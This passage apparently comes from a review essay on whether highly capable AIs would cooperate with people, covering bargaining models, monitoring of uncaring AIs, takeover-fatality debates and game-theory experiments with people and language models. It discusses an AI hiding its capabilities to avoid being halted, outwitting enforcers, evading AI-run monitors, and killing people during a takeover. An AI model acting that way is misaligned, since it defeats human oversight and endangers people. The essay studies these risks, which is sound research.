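The trend also requires the AI to have a goal it can't satisfy. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. About 42% of them required a care weight of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when that value stayed fixed. The percentage depends on the ranges Mohseni chose, so it is not a probability, but the comparison shows how much the pessimistic conclusion depends on insatiable goals. The AI that wants 32 paperclips could still use people's resources for another check, but that check would be worth so little to it that a slight concern for people might outweigh it.

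### Stopping before the AI becomes independent

People could try to halt an AI's development before it stopped needing them. But they would have to know when to do so, and an AI that wanted its development to continue would have a reason to seem less capable than it was. Mohseni points out that even an AI that cares about people would have this reason. So catching an AI hiding its abilities would not show that it was misaligned.

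A moderately caring AI could even make people more likely to stop too soon. In one of Mohseni's examples, people wastefully halt development in 65% of cases when the AI doesn't care about them. A halt is wasteful if both sides would have gained from continuing on terms the AI could be held to. When the care weight is 0.8, the share rises to 86%, because the more caring AI gives people a better deal at first and they have more to lose from a bad one later. The wasteful halts disappear only when the weight is very close to 1.

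Mohseni recommends binding AIs to future terms while people can still halt development, because people will have less bargaining power later. But an AI might eventually outwit whoever enforced those terms, and the same problem applies to an AI's promises in general.

### How uncaring AIs could spread

A single AI that cares about humans might not be enough to make cooperation last, because caring means giving up resources. Suppose one version of an AI leaves people a tenth of the resources it controls, and another keeps everything. If versions that keep more resources spread faster, the second will take over unless somebody penalises it.

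Let q be the chance that monitors catch an uncaring AI, and σ the fraction of its resources that it loses when they do. Let a be the share that caring AIs leave to people. Uncaring AIs spread when

σ × q < a.

If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, uncaring AIs lose 15% on average. Caring AIs give away 10%, so the uncaring ones die out. If monitors catch only a fifth, uncaring AIs lose 6% on average and spread.

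The danger is greater if AIs do the monitoring. If only caring AIs report offenders, the chance of getting caught falls as uncaring AIs become more common. If that chance starts at 50%, the expected penalty falls below 10% once a third of the AIs are uncaring. Uncaring AIs die out when they make up less than a third of the population and take over when they make up more. This is a good reason to use monitors from outside the population they watch.

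Mohseni counts it as a penalty when a developer retires an AI or a customer stops using it. The comparison with dog breeding therefore fits the model, as long as the breeders catch enough of the bad dogs. But the model assumes that AIs spread by keeping resources. If they spread mainly because customers like them, caring AIs might have the advantage.

### An AI that could simply leave people alone

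Matthew Barnett, who has argued for giving AIs more freedom, objects that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who want only a comfortable life takes few resources, so an AI with a limited goal would gain little by taking what they have.

Mohseni accepts much of this. If an AI can get everything it wants without touching what people own, people are no worse off than before when bargaining fails. But an AI could make people poorer without attacking them, for example by outbidding them for land and energy for its data centres. Barnett's objection is therefore strongest for an AI whose needs are limited or lie mostly away from Earth.

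People may want to be able to correct an AI as well as live comfortably beside it. Suppose they care about control and comfort equally, and full control would give them a 50% chance of correcting an AI that is otherwise achieving its goal completely. In Mohseni's model, an AI that could dictate the terms would need a care weight of at least 0.5 to accept full control. With a 90% chance of correction, it would need at least 0.64, so better oversight requires a more caring AI, even if its goal is limited.

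### Lasting partnerships in biology

Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, were once separate organisms and have survived inside much larger cells for over a billion years. Their survival seems to show that a very unequal partnership can last. Mohseni replies that the larger cell usually still needs its mitochondria, and that most of their genes have moved into its nucleus, which gives the larger cell control over them. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work.

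Farm animals have also lasted, partly because people control their breeding. An AI might keep humanity going for a very long time in a similar way, but humans would be in the position of the animals.

### Whether the law could protect people

Retired people can live on their savings without producing anything that others need. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2009 that humans might do the same among more capable machines, as long as everyone accepted the same law. This wouldn't require the machines to share human values.

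However, courts protect a pensioner's savings in a society that can punish thieves and where most people hope to retire one day. Machines that never retired would not have that reason to support pensions. They might want secure property among themselves, but they could have that without letting humans own anything. Similarly, the rights to trade and own property that Salib and Goldstein propose would keep the peace only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules.

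Mohseni also asks who would enforce the law once people could not. If another AI did it, people would depend on that AI's concern for them. If the law were a constraint built into every AI, it would be a form of alignment. This is a good reply to the claim that law makes alignment unnecessary. Still, it might be easier to build an AI that reliably respects property than one that gives human welfare a weight of 0.99, so law could make the alignment problem smaller without removing it.

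### Whether an AI would spare people a tiny share

An AI might let people live with much less than they had before, but Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a completely indifferent AI would not let them live. It could use living things as fuel, and if it captured all the Sun's energy, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and Soares thought it would be easier to kill them than to watch them forever.

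Yudkowsky has made a similar argument against people who think the solar system is big enough for everyone. The sunlight that the Earth needs would matter to an AI about as much as $77 matters to Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. But Yudkowsky pointed out that Arnault would not give someone $77 unless he wanted to, even though he could afford it.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that an AI might well want to keep humans alive. In a reply to Soares, he guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, mostly by avoiding a delay of perhaps a month from keeping the Earth habitable while it built its industry. Even a slight preference for people's survival could therefore be enough for it to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that to preserve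 the environment or respect gods they don't believe in. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than to 99%.

Soares answered that his post was only about AIs that don't care at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but doubted that this would save us. People who set out to preserve nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and in doing so change nature almost beyond recognition. Similarly, an AI that was slightly fond of humans might replace us with something it liked better. Soares thought getting an AI to care even a little about people as they are would be nearly as hard as aligning it completely.

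They also seem to disagree about how a rich AI would regard a small loss. Suppose an AI could make a million paperclips out of the Earth and values human survival as much as a thousand paperclips. If every paperclip is worth the same to it, it will destroy the Earth whether it owns ten other planets or ten billion, because it gains a million paperclips either way. Mohseni's formula gives the same result. In a universe ten times as large, people would need a share one-tenth the size, but any given share would produce ten times as much, so the AI would have to care about people just as much as before to spare them.

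The result is different if each paperclip matters less to the AI the more it has. With ten billion planets, it might care so little about another million paperclips that even a very slight concern for people could outweigh them. Most people value extra money less as they get richer, which is why Christiano's comparison with human spending is persuasive. Nobody knows whether an AI would have preferences like that or would value every paperclip equally.

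An AI's slight concern for humans would also have to keep it from killing them while it was still fighting for power. Christiano thought mass killing was more likely then than after an AI had won and was using the Earth peacefully. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of beating them. Rival AIs might also ruin the Earth in a race to build more factories, since a lead of a few days could decide who controlled everything afterwards. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives boiling oceans as one way that rapid industrial growth could kill people, unless the AIs cared enough to use resources to keep them alive. An AI in such a race could lose the war by sparing people, and a willingness to spend a billionth of its resources on them would not be enough to make it take that risk.

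## Whether more reasoning makes people and language models more cooperative

Nobody has yet built an AI that could do without people, but researchers can already test people and language models in the games that these arguments rely on. They can make the players think for longer, or compare better reasoners with worse ones, and see who cooperates more. The results depend heavily on whether the players expect to meet again.

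### Hurried and unhurried people

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a common project. In one version, four strangers get $4 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $8. But contributors get back only 50 cents of each dollar they put in, so someone who keeps their $4 while the others contribute everything ends up with $10 and the others with $6. This is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

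In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to such a project when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least ten. They argued that people cooperate by habit because it usually benefits them in daily life, and that reflection lets them notice when it won't. If so, thinking makes people more selfish, at least in an anonymous game played only once.

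Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of the experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants. Hurried participants contributed 0.37 percentage points less of their money than unhurried ones, practically no difference. In the original experiment, hurried participants contributed 8.6 points more by the same analysis, and 15.3 points more when Rand and his colleagues excluded everyone who had ignored the time limits.

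Leaving out people who miss the deadline can create an effect where none exists. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 80% of their money, the other half decide slowly and give 40%, and a deadline changes nobody's choice. If researchers drop everyone who misses the deadline, the hurried group's average rises from 60% to 80%. Almost anyone can obey an instruction to wait, so the average of the group told to wait stays at 60%. The deadline then seems to raise giving by 20 percentage points. In the replication, about two-thirds of the hurried participants missed the deadline. When Bouwmeester and colleagues left out everyone who had broken the time limits, a gap of 10.4 percentage points appeared.

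Since so few people met the deadline, the replication can't rule out a small effect on those who do decide faster. Ten seconds is also long enough to think, especially if people have already read the instructions at leisure. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (Capraro and Cococcioni, 2016) put the time limit on the instruction screen and found that extreme time pressure made people cooperate less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. How researchers describe the game may matter too. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014) found that time pressure raised contributions when researchers presented the game as a competition, but not when they presented it in the usual way.

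People's characters may matter more than how long they take to decide. *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs* found that people who generally cared about others' payoffs cooperated less the longer they took, while selfish people's choices were unrelated to decision time. The researchers only measured decision times, so this doesn't show that thinking longer caused the lower cooperation.

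On average, a little more thought seems to make hardly any difference to how generous people are in a one-shot game. That is disappointing for anyone who expected reflection to make people care more about others, though a Kantian could fairly reply that ten seconds of thought isn't much reflection. The finding about character, if it holds, fits Hume's view better, since he thought reasoning affects what people do only through what they already care about.

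### When people will meet again

More intelligent people seem to cooperate more when the same players meet repeatedly. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave people an intelligence test, divided them into groups with higher and lower scores, and had the members of each group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with each other. Both kinds of group began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. Agreeableness and conscientiousness had only temporary effects on cooperation.

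When each game was likely to end sooner, the difference between the groups disappeared. The higher scorers seem to have understood better what they would lose by provoking a partner they were going to meet again. If they had simply cared more about their partners, they should have cooperated more in the short games too. The result is good evidence for Hobbes's reply to the Foole and shows how better reasoning can increase cooperation without making anyone more altruistic.

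More reasoning may increase cooperation only when the players are about equally clever. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that people cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew each other's intelligence scores, because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In another game, where both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, higher scorers sometimes tried to force their preferred outcome. The gap between a person and a very capable AI would be far larger than between two people in a laboratory. An AI that expected people to make mistakes might likewise have less reason to rely on their cooperation.

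### Whether a moral argument makes people give

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues tested whether a good argument can make someone more generous, which a game does not test. Online participants could give part of a possible $10 bonus to charity. The researchers' own arguments did not raise donations, but a story about a child helped by charity raised them by about a dollar. In 2019 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest for a more effective argument.

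Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer wrote the winning entry. They pointed out that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight if they could afford it, while $25 can prevent someone in a poor country from going blind. They argued that a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much as one's own. People who read their argument gave about $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 for people who read an unrelated text.

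This supports Singer's view that giving reasons can widen people's concern. But the readers presumably already cared about children, and the argument included the thought of a child going blind, which is upsetting in itself. Hume could say that the argument only showed them where their sympathy could do the most good. The experiment can't show whether the same argument would move an agent with no sympathy, such as the AI that wanted only to deliver containers on time.

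### Language models that reason before they answer

Researchers can make a language model reason more by asking it to write out steps before it answers. Developers also sell "reasoning models", which they have trained to do this for every question.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested three early models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, against each other and some simple strategies. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but badly in games where they had to coordinate. GPT-4 in particular kept defecting after its partner had defected once.

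*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether reasoning makes models less cooperative. GPT-4o played a one-shot public goods game with four players. In 100 runs of each version, the model contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, but only 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation, by 58%.

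They then compared four pairs of models, with both models in each pair from the same company. In the dictator game, a model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none and can't respond. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who receives double.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
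|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude still cooperated almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma, and DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning. The dictator game is the closest of the three to a test of altruism, because giving can't benefit the giver. The reasoning models gave less in this game too, but still gave away more than a quarter of their points, which a purely selfish player would not do.

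The extra reasoning was also not neutral. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". So the experiment shows what happens when this model reasons about such games in its usual way, which may differ from what reasoning requires.

Li and Shirado also put copies of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, or benefiting from the project without contributing to it. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for four copies of o1.

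Four copies of one reasoning model cooperated only about 20% of the time. Hofstadter would have expected more cooperation, since copies are about as alike as players can be. But nobody had told the models that they were playing copies of themselves, and in another experiment most models did cooperate once they had information that the other player was similar enough. Perhaps these models can reason superrationally when the prompt suggests it but don't do so by default.

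### Free-riding when punishment is possible

Human groups often sustain cooperation by punishing free-riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) gave language models the same option, using a design economists had already tried with people. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them out equally. Before contributing, each copy chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. A punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from its target.

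Llama 3.3 70B, a model without special training in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens a round, about as many as people had (18.3). GPT-4o contributed 13.7 and DeepSeek-V3 14.3. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2, and most copies of o1-mini contributed almost nothing. When o1-mini explained its choices, it often wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

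Another reasoning model, o3-mini, fits the paper's title less well. Its contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. The highest setting had only one run, so the trend may be due to chance. At that setting, o3-mini earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished anyone, presumably because the punishments destroyed more tokens than the cooperation produced.

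The game also gave selfish players less reason to cooperate than most repeated games do. Players got a new identifier each round, so nobody could build a good reputation or repay a particular partner. In that respect the game resembled a series of one-shot games, where a self-interested reasoner should be expected to defect.

Models also use rewards and punishments differently from people. The people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested preferred rewards. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that models often punish the wrong members of a group. The models that did this most were already doing it in the first round, before anyone had punished them, so revenge can't explain it.

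Some failures to cooperate seem to come from poor reasoning about self-interest. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that could share information without losing anything, in a setting where sharing freely was the best policy for everyone. Some models still withheld information and tried to bargain with it. An agent that reasoned better should have noticed that it had nothing to gain by bargaining.

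### How newer models differ

Reasoning before choosing matters much less in newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o on four dilemmas. In the one-shot versions, all except GPT-4o defected nearly every time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train even their non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models.

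They then changed the games to give selfish players a reason to cooperate. In one version, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. In another, players met new partners each round but could see how those partners had behaved before. In other versions, players could let a mediator choose for them under rules they knew in advance, or agree on a contract that made them pay each other depending on what they did. The table gives the models' average score on a scale where 0% is what they would get if everyone defected and 100% if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the results of a simulation where higher-scoring models gradually replaced lower-scoring ones.

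| Arrangement | Average score | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation with new partners | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The models usually justified cooperating by pointing to their own gain. This strongly supports the claim that agents with selfish goals can cooperate under the right conditions, and the success of contracts lends some support to Salib and Goldstein's argument. The simulation also suggests an answer to Hendrycks's worry that competition will favour selfish AIs. Competition made things worse in the one-shot games, but it favoured cooperators when cheating led to later losses. However, no model in the experiment could break a contract or overpower its enforcer, and a very capable AI might be able to do both.

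*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The models were about equally good at coordination and differed only modestly in strategic reasoning.

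Turning reasoning on barely changed how often the models cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with reasoning and 39.8% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with reasoning and 28.5% without it. Cooperation varied much more by which company had trained the model, but the differences between companies also changed over time. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

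These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the most capable models played only against fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played each other. But different opponents can't explain the whole gap, because after a partner had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

The large differences in cooperation between equally skilled models fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, at least at present levels of ability, and support the view that an AI's treatment of others comes mainly from how developers trained it. The changes between generations show that a company's next model may not behave like its last. Payne and Alloui-Cros's *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) described Google's models as ruthless and OpenAI's as so cooperative that they did disastrously in hostile populations. A year later, Affonso found nearly the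 reverse among the two companies' smaller models.

Other researchers still find that newer models lean towards cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a cooperative bias in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is compatible with *CoopEval*, where models consistently defected in one-shot games but often cooperated in repeated ones, as clever people do.

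### Generous partners, extortioners and the last round

Newer models are also more selective about whom they cooperate with. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds against a program that was either generous or extortionate. They told the models that their partner's reputation was good, bad or unknown, and showed them a picture of the partner's facial expression after each round. They tested three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) in 702 games each, and three newer ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) in 180 games each.

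Both generations of Claude cooperated about 57% of the time on average. But taken as a group, the newer models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and only 17.7% with extortioners. The German students who played against similar programs had distinguished much less between the two. The partner's facial expression affected overall cooperation in the older models but had no significant effect on it in the newer ones.

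Like the German students, the newer models mostly refused to cooperate with extortioners, even though this lost them points. Their explanations often described refusing as a way to pressure the partner to change. That would make sense against a partner that could change, but these programs could not. The refusals suggest that people may find it harder to extort newer models than Press and Dyson's analysis of simple learners implied.

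The last round is a small test of whether players cooperate when the other side can no longer retaliate. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the final round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 cooperated if its partner had a good reputation; otherwise, its choice depended partly on the partner's expression. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10–20% for people.

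A player that defects only at the end of a game has probably been cooperating for its own gain. Critics of the argument from self-interest fear that an AI will do the same once it stops needing people. Cooperation that continues to the end is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may have led its models to value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the models may just not reason backwards from the end of the game.

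### How people treat cooperative machines

Cooperation between people and AIs also depends on what the people do. In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported nine experiments in which people played one-shot games with either another person or an AI. People cooperated less with the AI even though they expected it to be as cooperative as a human, so their behaviour did not come from distrust. When they expected their partner to cooperate, they were more willing to take advantage of an AI than of a human.

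*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people, while people in Japan cooperated about equally with both. The tendency to exploit machines therefore seems to be partly cultural and not a general fact about human reasoning. The paper also notes that AI partners can sometimes increase cooperation in repeated games when people don't know whether they are playing a human or a machine.

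People who exploit an AI in such a game may not be selfish in the ordinary sense. If they think the AI has no interests, they have nobody to be altruistic towards. But an AI that learned from this experience would have little reason to expect people to return its favours. That matters for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, since an AI will choose peace for selfish reasons only if it believes humans will too. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites older research in which letting a group discuss a dilemma sharply reduced defection, largely because people made promises and kept them. An AI that could talk with its partners might do better than one that only chose moves, if people felt bound by their promises to it.

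### Familiar games and unfamiliar ones

A model may cooperate or defect because it learned the answer from its training text. The models in *CoopEval* did best at the prisoner's dilemma, which appears in many textbooks, and Tewolde and colleagues thought its prominence in the training text might be the reason. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a game would end after each round, which makes a memorised answer less useful.

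As a different check, De Melo and colleagues replaced the prisoner's dilemma with a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives a player more whatever the other does, so even a completely selfish player should cooperate. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and sometimes gave the explanation that defecting was safer because their partner was competitive. They seem to have responded to the game's general resemblance to a dilemma without working out the payoffs. The newer models cooperated every time.

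This makes the older models' generosity harder to interpret. If GPT-4o sometimes defected when defecting could only hurt it, its cooperation in other games may not have reflected a considered preference either. The finding that reasoning made models selfish is also harder to interpret, because reasoning may have led some of them to take the payoffs into account for the first time.

The newer models' better results don't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because their developers had also changed the training data and much else. De Melo and colleagues also asked the newer models to explain every choice, while the older ones made most of theirs without explanations. The newer models still did better than the older ones at the harmony game when they had less room to think, so part of the improvement probably came from training.

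### What the prompt asks for

Small differences in the instructions can matter more than the model. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas when Li and Shirado gave it no goal, but only about half the time in *CoopEval*, where the researchers told it to maximise its own points. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, but in Affonso's games it cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% after its partner defected, which fits neither kindness nor strategy.

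When a model told to maximise its own points defects in a one-shot game, it may only be following instructions. An altruistic model that obeyed the instruction would also defect, just as a kind person might play ruthlessly at poker because those are the rules. The instruction is still reasonable for a study of whether selfish agents can cooperate.

Cooperation also depends on how many earlier rounds a model can see. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that in one dilemma, a version of Llama 4 playing without written reasoning cooperated 0.2% of the time when it could see one earlier round, 99.3% when it could see three, and never when it could see five. No plausible theory of the model's preferences would predict that pattern. The models behaved more consistently when they reasoned in writing first, so reasoning may stabilise a model's behaviour even where it doesn't make the model more cooperative.

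### Trained manners

Developers train language models to be helpful and polite, and this training may be why a model cooperates in a game. One sign of this is cooperation that doesn't respond to circumstances. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the open models tested either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed. The Qwen, Gemma and Falcon models barely varied.

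Models don't simply reproduce what people do, either. When people play a public goods game repeatedly, their contributions usually decline as they get tired of supporting free-riders. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found this decline in only one of twelve models. Seven of the eleven models with complete results contributed more at the end than at the start. A simple program that contributes if others do matched the human pattern better than nearly all of the models.

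Cooperating out of trained habit could still be valuable. A night nurse who leaves a patient's ring alone out of habit is safer than one who takes it. But a habit formed in ordinary conversations may not hold in situations the training never covered. A ten-round game with neutral labels is also a poor guide to how an AI would behave if it controlled a power station.

### Stated reasons and real stakes

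Researchers often look at a model's written reasoning to find out why it cooperated. Affonso found that the Gemini 3 models wrote about "trust" and "reputation" through the ninth round and then about "strategic" choices and defecting in the tenth, which fits their behaviour very well. But de Melo and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may be a justification produced after the fact. The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* wrote 8,807 private notes that were consistent with their actions, but that doesn't establish that the notes determined their choices.

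People in these experiments usually play for money they can take home. A model's points have no use outside the game, so it is not clear that Claude gives anything up when it gives away a third of them in the dictator game. Nor is it clear that o1 was greedy when it kept its points, since it gained nothing it could use. A test of altruism would have to make a model choose between helping someone and achieving something its training had led it to pursue, such as finishing a task. Agents in the information-sharing experiment did have tasks to complete, but they could help each other without giving anything up.
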